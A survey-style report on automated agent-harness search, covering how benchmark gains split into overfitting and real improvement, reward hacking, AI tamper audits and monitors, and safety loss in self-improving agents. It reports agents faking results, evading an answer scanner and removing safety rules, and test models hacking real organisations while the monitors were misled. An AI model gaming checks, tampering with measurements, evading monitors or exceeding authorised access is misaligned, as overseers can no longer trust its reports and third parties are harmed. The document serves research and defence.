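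ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games whose rules and goals the agent must discover. The score for each level depends on the square of the ratio of human actions to agent actions, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person earns a quarter of the points. The agent could take up to 2,000 actions per game. The starting harness was a version of VISTA, a strong harness for visual games, with its memory switched off.

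| What the agent can change during a game | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its notes, tools and other parts of the harness | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher on 19 games and lower on four when the whole harness could be changed than when it was fixed, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

One game shows why tools helped more than notes. GPT-5.6 Terra had to match small symbols, but it misread their size. When it could edit only its notes, it recorded long lists of failed combinations and completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it made a short program that read the symbols exactly and compared them under rotation and reflection. It then finished all six levels in 256 actions.

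These gains differ from the ones harness search usually aims for. The agent built a new harness for each game, and nobody tested whether the tools written for one game helped with another. The comparison limited actions in the game but not the computation spent on writing and running tools, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

A second experiment controlled for this better. Agents wrote programs to play five games from the EdgeBench benchmark, and time spent editing the harness counted toward a 12-hour limit. Changing the harness raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. Scores were higher with the changed harness in seven of the ten comparisons. The benefit is smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, but the agents started from Claude Code and Codex, so the gain did not come from repairing a crude harness.

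### Splitting a gain into three parts

Comparing total scores shows whether a search was worthwhile, but not what produced its gain. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures the parts of the gain separately by building two more harnesses. One is the original harness with enough extra computation to match the new one. The other is the new harness with any shortcuts found by an AI audit removed. A person reviews both the removals and how the computation was matched.

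The calculation needs four scores on the search set. Let *a* be the original harness's score, *b* its score with the extra computation, *c* the new harness's score and *d* its score without the shortcuts. The three parts are

$$T = b - a, \qquad O = c - d, \qquad G = d - b$$

*T* is the gain from extra computation without any search. *O* measures overfitting as the score the new harness loses when its shortcuts are removed. *G* is the rest of the total gain. Because the audit may miss some shortcuts, *O* is a lower bound on overfitting and *G* is an upper bound on real improvement.

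In one experiment, Meta-Harness raised the small model Qwen3-4B's score on 48 software repair tasks by 27.1 points, or 13 tasks. Based on the published shares, the 13 tasks divide as follows:

| Part | Share of the gain | Tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting (*O*) | 23% | 3 | A warning against patches that add 12 or more lines or delete 8 or more |
| Extra computation (*T*) | 23% | 3 | 1.44 times as many model calls |
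| Remainder (*G*) | 54% | 7 | Other changes, such as a warning when an edit has changed no file |

The limits on patch size came from attempts at the search tasks, where correct fixes were usually short, so they would discourage a longer correct fix. The warning about failed edits would help on almost any repair. The figure for computation is probably too high, because it comes from counting a task as solved if any of three attempts passed instead of any of two, and in real use a team would need a test to find the passing attempt.

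Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method. In the 21 with statistically significant gains, on average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra computation explained 14%, though these shares varied widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
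| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (varied creative answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

Thirteen of the 21 gains come from ALFWorld and LiveMath, which both have patterns that are easy to exploit. Different benchmarks could have produced a figure much lower than 54%.

On ALFWorld, Meta-Harness raised the score of an agent built on a 0.8-billion-parameter model from 0% to 100% on the search set, using a harness that never called the model. The harness had grown from 66 lines of code to 503. It listed 47 objects and their usual locations, and had fixed steps for tasks such as heating or cleaning something. It also solved 93.3% of held-out games, because the games share the same objects and rules.

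When a search produces a program that does ALFWorld's chores without calling a model, the program's score doesn't show whether the search can improve an agent. The program would probably fail if the household or the wording of its tasks changed. It might still suit a company that only ever needed those chores done, since the company wouldn't have to pay for a model.

LiveMath has a simpler flaw. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result is provable, and the option saying this was always the right answer. All three search methods found the pattern, including AHE, whose entire gain of 48.6 points with Claude Opus 4.8 came from it. The pattern continues in the held-out questions, where the 0.8-billion-parameter model with its new harness correctly answered all 53 questions that had this option, but only 22 of the other 71.

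Software repair gave the best results. For Qwen3-30B, the audit found no shortcuts and attributed 94% of a 33-point gain to the remainder. The new harness could detect when the model wrote a command the program could not read, which is useful in any project.

Even a high remainder does not guarantee a lasting gain. For two other Qwen models the remainder was 100%, yet their new harnesses did worse than the originals on held-out repairs. Because the search keeps the harness with the highest score, the total gain includes some luck, which this method does not count separately.

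A common safeguard is to choose the final harness by its score on a separate validation set. Ding and colleagues tried this in 16 Meta-Harness runs, and it improved the held-out score in ten and lowered it in six. It is worth doing, since it added 8.5 points on average on software repair. But a validation set drawn from a flawed benchmark usually has the same flaws.

### More reliable, or able to do more?

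Suppose the shop gets ten kinds of complaint. The old harness handles six of them correctly half the time and always fails the other four, so its pass@1 is 30%. A new harness handles the same six correctly every time and still always fails the other four. Its pass@1 is 60%, but it can't resolve any new kinds of complaint.

In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) distinguish *elicitation*, which makes existing successes more frequent, from *expansion*, which is success on tasks that the agent could not solve before. To tell them apart, they gave agents up to 128 attempts at each task. If a new harness has a much higher success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) but solves nearly the same share of tasks at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128), the gain is mostly elicitation.

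Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer, produced a new harness that let a small model outperform a much larger one on single attempts at LawBench, a benchmark where models predict criminal charges from case descriptions. The larger model caught up at 11 attempts.

| Model and harness | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, original harness | 18.9% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, new harness | 44.0% | 56% |
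| GPT-OSS-120B, original harness | 28.0% | 60% |

The new harness raised the small model's pass@1 by 25.1 points, and 21.0 of those came from 49 cases that the model had already solved at least once with the original harness. The model also solved seven cases it had never solved before, but no longer solved four that it had. With only 100 cases, the larger model's final four-point lead could easily be luck. The small model's loss of its 16-point lead is much less likely to be.

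This may be partly because the original harness drew a new random set of labeled examples for each attempt, so 64 attempts would often include a helpful example. The new harness looks for relevant examples every time, which improves a single attempt but leaves less to gain from repeats.

A new harness can expand the set of problems an agent is able to solve when the agent has to find information. In one question from HotpotQA, the agent had to identify the producer of the film *Blow Out* and then look him up. The original harness repeated the whole question as its second search and never found the article about the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts, so even many more retries would probably not have helped. The new harness searched for his name, found the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and answered correctly in 122.

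The new harnesses barely increased the number of the hardest HotpotQA questions solved. The published percentages imply 41 such questions. Over 128 attempts, the small model Qwen3-8B solved 29 with the original harness and 29 or 30 with the new ones, while the larger Qwen3-32B solved 32. A further search that concentrated on hard questions made successes more frequent but did not increase the number solved. On 63 hard AppWorld tasks, however, the new harnesses raised the number solved from 52 to 56 and 58.

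The shop mainly needs elicitation, because its agent gets one attempt at each customer's complaint. Expansion matters more to a team that plans to train a model on successful attempts, because the team needs examples of tasks that the model can't yet do reliably.

Kim and colleagues also moved the text classification harness to three new datasets. Its pass@64 was 6 to 11 points lower than the original harness's on all three. On the dataset of bank customers' questions, the harness sometimes gave two labels where only one was allowed. It had learned a format that allows several labels, which suits LawBench because one case can involve several charges.

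### Searches designed to carry over

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (AHE) reports that its harness solved about as many tasks on SWE-bench Verified as the starting harness did, with fewer tokens. This partly addresses these criticisms, because it is evidence against the idea that the harness works merely by using more tokens on each task. Two methods that only add text to the prompt did worse than the starting harness, which scored 75.2%. ACE scored 74.6% with 29% more tokens, and Training-Free GRPO scored 74.2% with 11% more.

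Newer methods try to prevent overfitting during the search itself. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) bars the proposer from mentioning a specific task, test or project file in any edit, and requires it to consider whether the change would help with software it has never seen. After a failure, the agent also reports any difficulties it had using the harness, and the system keeps only the reports that the trace supports. The system tests code edits and instruction edits separately, then merges the useful ones.

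The experiment used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for the search and held out the other 450 for the final test. The model was GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning switched off.

| Harness | Search set | Held-out set | Search rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% | |
| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% | 20 |
| Ban on task-specific edits only | 62.0% | 58.4% | 2 |
| Ban and agent feedback | 66.0% | 55.8% | 12 |
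| Full HarnessCompass | 66.0% | 60.4% | 5 |

About a third of AHE's gain carried over to the held-out tasks, compared with almost three quarters of HarnessCompass's. If each task was attempted once, the standard error of the difference between two held-out scores is about 3.3 points. HarnessCompass's 8.8-point gain over the starting harness is therefore probably real, but its 5.7-point lead over AHE is less certain. The ban on task-specific edits accounts for most of the held-out gain and is easy to copy.

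However, the starting point was very weak. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning scored 75.2% on the same benchmark in AHE's starting harness, which also had only a shell, while HarnessCompass reached 61.0% over all 500 tasks. The two test systems differ in other ways, but a team should probably turn reasoning on before running a search, and some of the gain might then disappear. Zhang and colleagues also compare success and search rounds but not computation per task, so extra computation could explain part of the improvement.

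*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Its search allows fewer changes at once as it goes on, which makes the effect of each change easier to identify. A critic rejects edits written for particular tasks before they are scored. An edit that raises token use must also raise the score enough to justify the increase, and parts that stop helping become candidates for deletion.

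The main test used legal work to search for a harness, then ran it unchanged on three other sets of office tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the executor. The last column averages the results from those three sets.

| Harness | Legal tasks, search set | Legal tasks, held-out set | Other office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
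| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

All four methods improved by similar amounts on held-out legal tasks. Only the other benchmarks showed clear differences between them, which supports Ding and colleagues' warning that held-out tasks from the same source can be too easy a test.

RRSI's harness used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.56 million for the starting harness. Some of its gain may therefore come from extra computation, and Xia and colleagues did not give the starting harness the same budget. But extra tokens alone seem unlikely to explain the gain, because the same search without RRSI's restrictions produced a harness that used 3.80 million tokens and scored only 40.3 on the other office tasks.

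A model graded some of these office tasks, so the search might also have favored harnesses whose outputs score higher with a model grader without being better. Engineering design tasks avoid this problem because simulators grade them, and RRSI gained 4.3 points there on a benchmark that the search had not used. In coding, its gains on SWE-bench Verified were only 1.8 points with Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.2 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, both within noise.

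Searching on several kinds of task at once can also discourage narrow edits. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) drew each batch from five benchmarks and let each model edit its own harness, starting from 49 lines of code. On held-out tasks from those benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.95 points on average and GLM-5.3 gained 5.26. Xu ran the search three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, and all three harnesses scored within a point of each other, so the gain is unlikely to be luck.

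Weaker models did less well. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.93 points, which could be noise, and GPT-5.6 Luna finished below its starting score. The two successful models only matched Codex and Claude Code, the ready-made harnesses for their model families, so a team already using one of those would have gained little. On five benchmarks not used in the search, the GPT-5.6 Sol harness averaged about 12.5 points more than the starting harness, but nearly all of that gain came from one web research benchmark.

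### Which results really conflict?

Several of the disagreements have ordinary explanations.

| Results that seem to conflict | What differs |
|---|---|
| AHE gained 7.3 points in its original test, but 2.1 on average in the test by Wang and colleagues | The later test left out AHE's web research, used five rounds instead of ten, made one attempt per task instead of two, and used repaired tasks on which GPT-5.4 started about six points higher |
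| AHE gained nothing on held-out tasks in one study and 3.1 points in another | The first had 34 held-out tasks and the second had 450, so the first could easily have missed a gain of three points |
| Harness search did poorly on Terminal-Bench and well in games | On Terminal-Bench one harness had to serve every task, while each game had its own |
| Meta-Harness did well on new text datasets in its own paper and badly in the study by Kim and colleagues | The first compared it with ACE on single attempts, the second with a simpler harness over 64 attempts, and each ran its own search |
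| Software repair improved by 27 and 33 points for two small Qwen models, but not at all for Claude Opus 4.8 with AHE | The small models started with far more failures that a harness could fix |

The length of the search may also matter. Huang and colleagues found that two models produced better harnesses when their search budget rose from 24 to 48 hours, so Wang and colleagues may have underestimated the method by running only five rounds. Their own test with ten rounds makes this less likely for Terminal-Bench.

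It is still unclear whether restricting the edits makes gains carry over. Zhang and colleagues and Xia and colleagues report that it does, but each group tested its own method, and neither gave the original harness equal computation on the held-out tasks. Wang and colleagues equalized computation, but they tested AHE, which has no such restrictions. A decisive experiment would compare a method that restricts edits with the original harness, giving both equal computation on tasks from a source that the search had never used.

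The shop could run a small version of this experiment. It would collect 1,000 complaints from a later month, including some false ones, and test three versions on a copy of its database. If the old harness handles 61% correctly, the old harness with three attempts and a majority vote handles 66%, and the new harness handles 69% using as much computation as the three attempts, then five points of the eight-point gain come from extra computation and three from a better harness. A three-point difference is only about 1.4 standard errors if the results are independent, so the shop would want more complaints before trusting it.

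## Can optimizing on outcomes teach the system to cheat, and can people review what changed?

Even a fair comparison on new complaints is only as good as its verifier. Suppose the shop's verifier checks only that each complaint ends with a refund on record and a closed ticket. A search could find a harness that refunds $1 on every complaint and closes the ticket. That harness would get a perfect score while almost every customer with a valid claim lost money. This could happen without any change to the model's weights and without the proposer intending to cheat, because the search keeps whichever harness scores highest. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure.

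### Why held-out tasks don't catch it

An overfitted harness usually does worse on held-out tasks, so testing on them can reveal the overfitting. The $1 harness would do just as well on held-out tasks because the same verifier scores them, so this test would not expose its problem.

| What raised the score | Example in the shop | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to particular tasks | A rule that names certain orders | New complaints |
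| A shortcut that works across the whole benchmark | Always refunding the first order listed, because the test database lists the disputed one first | The same complaints with the orders shuffled |
| Gaming the verifier | A $1 refund for everyone | A second check, such as comparing the amount with the policy |
| Tampering with the measurement | Code that records every attempt as a success | An independent rerun |

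*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHASE, a system for finding shortcuts of the second kind. After each harness edit, another AI looks for a change in the benchmark's format that keeps every task and answer the same but shrinks the harness's gain. If the gain also shrinks on fresh tasks, later harnesses have to perform well under the new format too.

Zhu and colleagues changed the layout of the problem descriptions and the order of fields in tool outputs on 21 hard software tasks. The gain from HarnessEvolve's harness fell from 8.57 points to 3.81, while the gain from CHASE's fell only from 11.43 to 10.48. These figures are consistent with five attempts per task, in which case the first drop would be from nine extra passes to four, which is weak evidence. The contrast was larger on an artificial benchmark with known shortcuts. After they removed the shortcuts, CHASE's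 harness scored 38.3% and HarnessEvolve's scored 18.3%. But CHASE never changes the scoring rule, so the $1 harness would pass all its tests.

An agent can pass a task undeservedly without trying to cheat. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that put seven requested tests in a new file instead of the existing file the task required, and passed because the verifier was too weak to detect this. Another agent had a clue about the correct output and invented a constant that happened to produce a match. Only the second looks like cheating, but a harness search would reward both.

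### Cases from self-improving agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues report in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that their self-rewriting coding agent raised its score on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0% with a frozen model. In a side experiment, they used it to reduce false claims about tool use, such as reporting a test that the agent never ran. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking code used to detect these claims.

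*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) looked for such edits in the published records of several systems. It counts an edit as tampering if the edit makes results look better than they are or breaks a rule that the process depends on, such as a limit on data access. In one large and mostly harmless change, two lines replace the agent's measured accuracy with 100% before saving it. An AI auditor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the code changes from every round. It flagged at least one edit in 84.6% of rounds for ADAS, 73.6% for HyperAgents, 63.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 18.3% for AFlow, which searches for workflows.

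Some flagged edits also remained in the best final agents, which contained an average of 5.2 in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some of these edits were made in the first ten rounds of runs that lasted 80 to 100 rounds.

These rates include careless record-keeping as well as deliberate cheating, because the definition ignores both intent and whether the edit raised the score. In a test with planted edits, the auditor flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would flag something in almost half of all rounds with ten harmless edits. It also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

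Selecting agents by score does not always make them cheat more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured reward hacking on 38 cases of a kind of programming that was not used to select the agents. The first agent cheated in 55% of cases, a later one in 39% and the latest in 32%, compared with 39% for an agent designed by people. The fall from 55% to 32% is about two standard errors. It may have helped that the system selected agents using a separate signal from the one they optimized during a task.

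### Safeguards and what they miss

Most of the protections in use are ordinary software security. AHE, for example, restricts the proposer to the harness's own folder, so the proposer can't reach the verifier or the model settings. AHE can also undo each edit separately.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, needs stricter rules because its verifiers run code that the agent wrote. Each verifier rebuilds the program from source and runs it under a restricted account that can't read the expected outputs or write to the reward file. It also stops the agent's processes before calculating the score. One task is to write an interpreter, a program that runs code, for the language Lua. Its tests include Lua programs that should stop with an error, because an interpreter that ignored all errors could otherwise pass.

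| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only verifier and model settings | Edits to the score, or a switch to a stronger model | Harnesses that exploit a weak check | In use in AHE, without a comparison run that lacked it |
| Limited edit area | Changes to logs and permissions | Harmful edits inside the area | The same |
| Hidden tests | Rules copied from particular tests | Shortcuts that the hidden tests share | Tested by Zhu and colleagues, among others |
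| Version history and rollback | Lasting damage to the harness's files | Actions the agent has already taken | In use, but dependent on someone noticing the problem |
| AI audits | Some tampering and answer lookup | At least 13% of planted tampering | Tested by Wang and colleagues |
| Human approval | Edits that look wrong | Edits that look harmless | Widely recommended, including by LangChain, but not measured in these studies |

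In Evo-Bench, an AI audit caught cheating that a simpler check had missed. The proposers could read the correct answers to validation tasks, but the executor worked in a separate sandbox without them. A scanner searched the output of web and shell tools for known benchmark answers, and any attempt that had obtained them scored zero. Huang and colleagues then had an AI read the full traces. The AI found that one of the nine models, MiniMax M3, had tried to evade the scanner, so the researchers set the affected scores to zero as well.

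*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that rollback covers only effects the recovery system can reverse, and recommends spending limits for actions with serious consequences. The shop could undo a bad edit in seconds, but it could not easily recover 300 refunds. The proposer also has to recognize when to roll back. In Evo-Bench, Qwen3.6-27B produced a harness that scored 49.7 on validation tasks, then finished with one that scored 45.4. The model attributed the difference largely to noise and never restored the better version.

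A spending limit should be enforced outside the harness. Xu warns that an agent editing its own harness may remove safety restrictions written there. Agents can also easily bypass written rules over long runs, according to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026). If the payment service enforces the refund limit, no edit to the harness can raise it.

A team can also measure safety separately, so that a search can't trade it away unnoticed. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, score each harness once for whether its code works and once for whether the code resists attacks. They then choose the harness whose lower score is highest:

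$$H^{\dagger} = \arg\max_{H} \min\left(f_{\text{func}}(H),\, f_{\text{sec}}(H)\right)$$

Here *f*<sub>func</sub> is the score for working code and *f*<sub>sec</sub> is the score for security. The shop could use the same rule with one score for approving valid complaints and one for rejecting false ones. A harness that approved everything would get 100% on the first and zero on the second, so its overall score would be zero. The rule still requires both verifiers to be sound. In the coding experiments, searching for working code alone made the code only slightly more secure.

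### Does cheating show up in an optimized prompt?

Supporters of harness changes argue that they are easier to oversee than weight changes, because people can read each edit, trace its effect and undo it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tested whether people can read the edits, using three deliberately flawed tasks.

- In a multiple-choice test, half the questions included a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the model earned its reward by giving that answer.
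- In conversations about delusional beliefs, the model earned its reward by agreeing with users who trusted AI and by giving sensible answers to skeptical users.
- In a word puzzle, the instructions asked the model to criticize its own solution, but honest criticism could lead the AI grader to mark the solution down.

Researchers used GEPA to optimize prompts for the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and separately trained the same model with reinforcement learning. A second model then searched the optimized prompts and the trained models' written reasoning for a clear statement of the trick used to cheat. Among the versions that cheated often, it found the trick stated more consistently in the prompts than in the reasoning on all three tasks. The prompts usually contained a detailed description, whereas the reasoning contained a passing mention, if any.

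The prompts were also easy to repair because, unlike trained weights, they contained written instructions that could be deleted. When a model deleted the ones that described the trick, cheating fell and the quality of the answers rose.

The experiment favored prompts in several ways. Biddulph and Carroll chose tricks simple enough for a model to use without written reasoning, and they expect a smaller difference with complex ones. Most of their GEPA runs asked for reward-hacking strategies, though a smaller comparison without that request found a difference in the same direction. When they had a model clean up the prompts, they also told it which trick to remove.

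Readable prompts also have drawbacks. On two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as training did. A few prompts caused cheating without describing it. A prompt can also leave out a bad habit that the model already has. If the shop's model tended to promise refunds too early, and the verifier rewarded those promises, the model could earn that reward without any mention of the habit in the prompt.

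Teams that train a model can still use GEPA to inspect the result. Given the trained model's answers and rewards, GEPA can write a prompt that imitates the answers. People can then read the prompt to learn some of what the training taught the model.

### When there is too much to review

A one-page prompt is easier to review than AHE's long shell tool or ACE's playbooks. The proposer's forecasts are little help in deciding what to check, since in AHE they missed most regressions.

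Wang and colleagues measured how well AI reviewers check large code changes. They planted pairs of edits, one tampered and one harmless, in real changes from three self-improving systems. When told which lines to judge, Claude Opus 5 was right 90.4% of the time. Finding the tampered lines in the whole change was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol found the most, 86.7%, but also flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits. The much cheaper Luna found 74.9%.

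Suppose the shop's search makes 40 edits and four of them involve tampering. At Luna's rates, the auditor would flag about three of the four and two harmless edits. A person could then read five edits instead of 40, but would probably miss one case of tampering. Neither this experiment nor the one on prompts tested human reviewers, so it is unclear how often a busy engineer would catch the same edits.

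### Agents that become less safe as they improve

Some harmful changes look harmless even to a careful reader. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents refused to write harmful code before and after the agents improved themselves at ordinary programming. They then tried simple fixes that added a cautionary instruction.

| What changed | Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | With the fix |
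|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow, optimized with AFlow | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The share of harmful requests that the agent completed rose from 0.6% to 20.6% in the first case and from 54.4% to 83.1% in the second. These models are old, and the increase may be smaller in newer ones.

The optimized workflow wrote three answers and combined them, much like the majority voting that has been useful in other searches, so a reviewer would have had little reason to reject it. But the combining step tended to select the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request can also be the most dangerous one.

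Memory can mislead an agent in the same way. In a simulation, a customer service agent kept records of its conversations and the ratings it received. Its behavior was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. Soon afterward, by round 60, it had started treating refunds as a way to earn ratings. The record that caused this was accurate, so someone checking the memory for errors would not have removed it.

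Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which past experience favored a harmful shortcut. Seven leading models took an unsafe action in 71.8% of these cases on average, but never did so without memory. Telling the models to treat memories only as references lowered the rate to 51.4%. The researchers designed the cases to tempt the models, so the rates in ordinary use would probably be much lower.

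Training a model's weights can also make an agent less safe. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) cites an agent that trained itself to operate a computer, and whose rate of unsafe actions on a safety benchmark rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The survey found reports of similar declines in safety whether agents changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

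The two routes differ more in how well a team can repair the damage. Removing the memory eliminated the unsafe behavior in the 40 cases. When Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model extra safety training, its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. A team can also restore an earlier copy of the weights, but this erases everything the model has learned since. With memories, a team can often delete one and keep the rest.

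Harness changes are therefore easier to reverse than weight changes, and short ones are easier to read. But people can't reliably predict how an edit will affect safety by reading it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends treating each harness change like a code change to a safety-critical system. For the shop, that would mean rerunning its tests with false complaints and forbidden requests after every change, including changes to memory.

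### Test agents that reached the real internet

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. In August, it found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed. In each test, the model was instructed to find a secret on a fictional target and told that it had no internet access. But the outside partner that built the tests had misconfigured the environment, so the models were online.

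In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into outside systems but stopped when it identified them as real.

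Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But the models' behavior mattered too. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident with no misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions online.

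The investigation also showed how a trace can mislead its readers. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It withdrew that view in its September assessment. Investigators had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 trace with stronger signs that the systems were real, and the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed this incident because it accepted the model's explanation.

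Anthropic responded by hardening its test environments, extending its monitoring and setting requirements for partners that run tests without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Isolating a test environment works for every model and does not depend on the model's judgment. But isolation would not protect anyone after release, when many agents need the internet to do their work. Anthropic is therefore also changing its training and has added tests for this behavior.

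### Why a weak harness can make a model look safe

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help with serious harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack. If the harness used for the test loses track of long tasks or lacks a needed tool, the model may fail because of problems an attacker could easily fix. The test then understates what the model can do.

Evo-Bench recently measured how large this effect can be, although it doesn't test dangerous abilities. On difficult search tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 11.7 with a bare harness and 46.7 with one built by engineers. Huang and colleagues chose tasks because they respond to better harnesses, so the gap would usually be smaller on other tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2, which wasn't filtered this way, *Agentic Harness Engineering* reports that GPT-5.4 solved 47.2% of tasks in the OpenCode harness and 71.9% in Codex.

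Suppose a developer requires extra protection for any model that scores above 30 on a test of dangerous skills. With a gap like the one in Evo-Bench, the same model could score well below 30 in one harness and well above it in another. Evaluators should use the strongest harness they can find or build, give the model several attempts, and repeat the test when better harnesses appear. Better harnesses can also make a model with downloadable weights more dangerous after release, even though its weights never change.

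The harness also affects whether a model refuses. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, changing only the workflow made a Qwen model refuse far fewer harmful requests. A company that builds an agent should therefore measure refusals in the finished agent, because the model developer's figure may not apply to it.

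## What does it take to maintain an improved harness?

A harness can get worse without anyone editing it. Its instructions and code suit a particular model and particular tasks, tools and tests, and all of these change after release.

| What changes | Part that used to help the shop | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model | An instruction to double-check every reply | The new model checks anyway, so each reply takes longer and costs more |
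| The tasks | A rule to ask for a photo of damaged goods | The shop starts selling gift codes, and nobody can photograph a code that fails |
| The tools | The note "A 403 from payments means identity is unverified" | The payment service starts returning 403 for expired cards too, so the agent repeats identity checks |
| The tests | Complaints that only good versions handled correctly | Every version now passes them, so they no longer help the team choose between versions |

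### Parts that a newer model no longer needs

Many harness parts make up for a weakness in the model. A better model may not have that weakness, but the part still uses tokens and time. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work early, so Anthropic had its harness start agents with fresh contexts. Claude Opus 4.5 did not wrap up early, which made the context resets unnecessary.

Anthropic's system for building applications, with its planner, generator and evaluator, shrank in the same way. Its engineer first cut it back drastically while trying new ideas. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which missing parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time and reviewed how each removal affected the finished application.

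| Part | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh contexts | Removed for Opus 4.5 | The model no longer rushed to finish |
| Sprints | Removed for Opus 4.6 | The generator worked coherently for over two hours without them |
| Evaluator after each sprint | Moved to the end of the build | The generator could do more alone, but still left features unfinished |
| Planner | Kept | Without it, the generator built applications with fewer features |

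Anthropic gives no scores for these removals. The later build cost less, but it used a different request and a different model, so the difference in cost does not measure what the removals saved.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes a much larger cut, the deletion of more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. This caused no measurable loss on the company's coding tests, but Anthropic doesn't say how large those tests were, so they might have missed a small loss.

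*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports how removing parts of automatically improved harnesses affected the scores of two small models. For the 9-billion-parameter model, removing a mid-task checkpoint, a check before finishing or a set of blocked actions changed the score by no more than noise. Removing a file of lessons lowered the held-out score by 0.076, and removing a ledger along with the controls that depended on it lowered it by 0.145.

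Those two losses overlap. With the ledger but no lessons, the model did about as well as with no harness, while with both it scored 0.092 higher. Conversely, when two parts catch the same mistake, removing either one alone can look harmless. Removing parts one at a time is a good way to find those that might be unnecessary, but the team should also test the final combination.

Removals from the harness need testing on held-out tasks as much as additions do. For the 4-billion-parameter model, removing the check before finishing did not lower the score on the development tasks, but it lowered the held-out score by 0.077.

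### Instructions that start to do harm

Some outdated parts of a harness make results worse. Claude Code's old prompt told the model to write no code comments by default, because older models often wrote incorrect ones. The rule was wrong for complex code and for users who wanted documentation, and it sometimes contradicted other instructions in the same request. The new prompt tells the model to match the surrounding code.

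A newer model may also follow an old instruction too literally. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, a code review prompt that asks only for serious bugs can make the model report fewer of the bugs it finds. The guide recommends asking for every bug and filtering the results afterward. It also warns that the model may refuse requests to write out its reasoning. That could affect Anthropic's 2025 routine for testing tools, in which the model wrote out its reasoning before each tool call.

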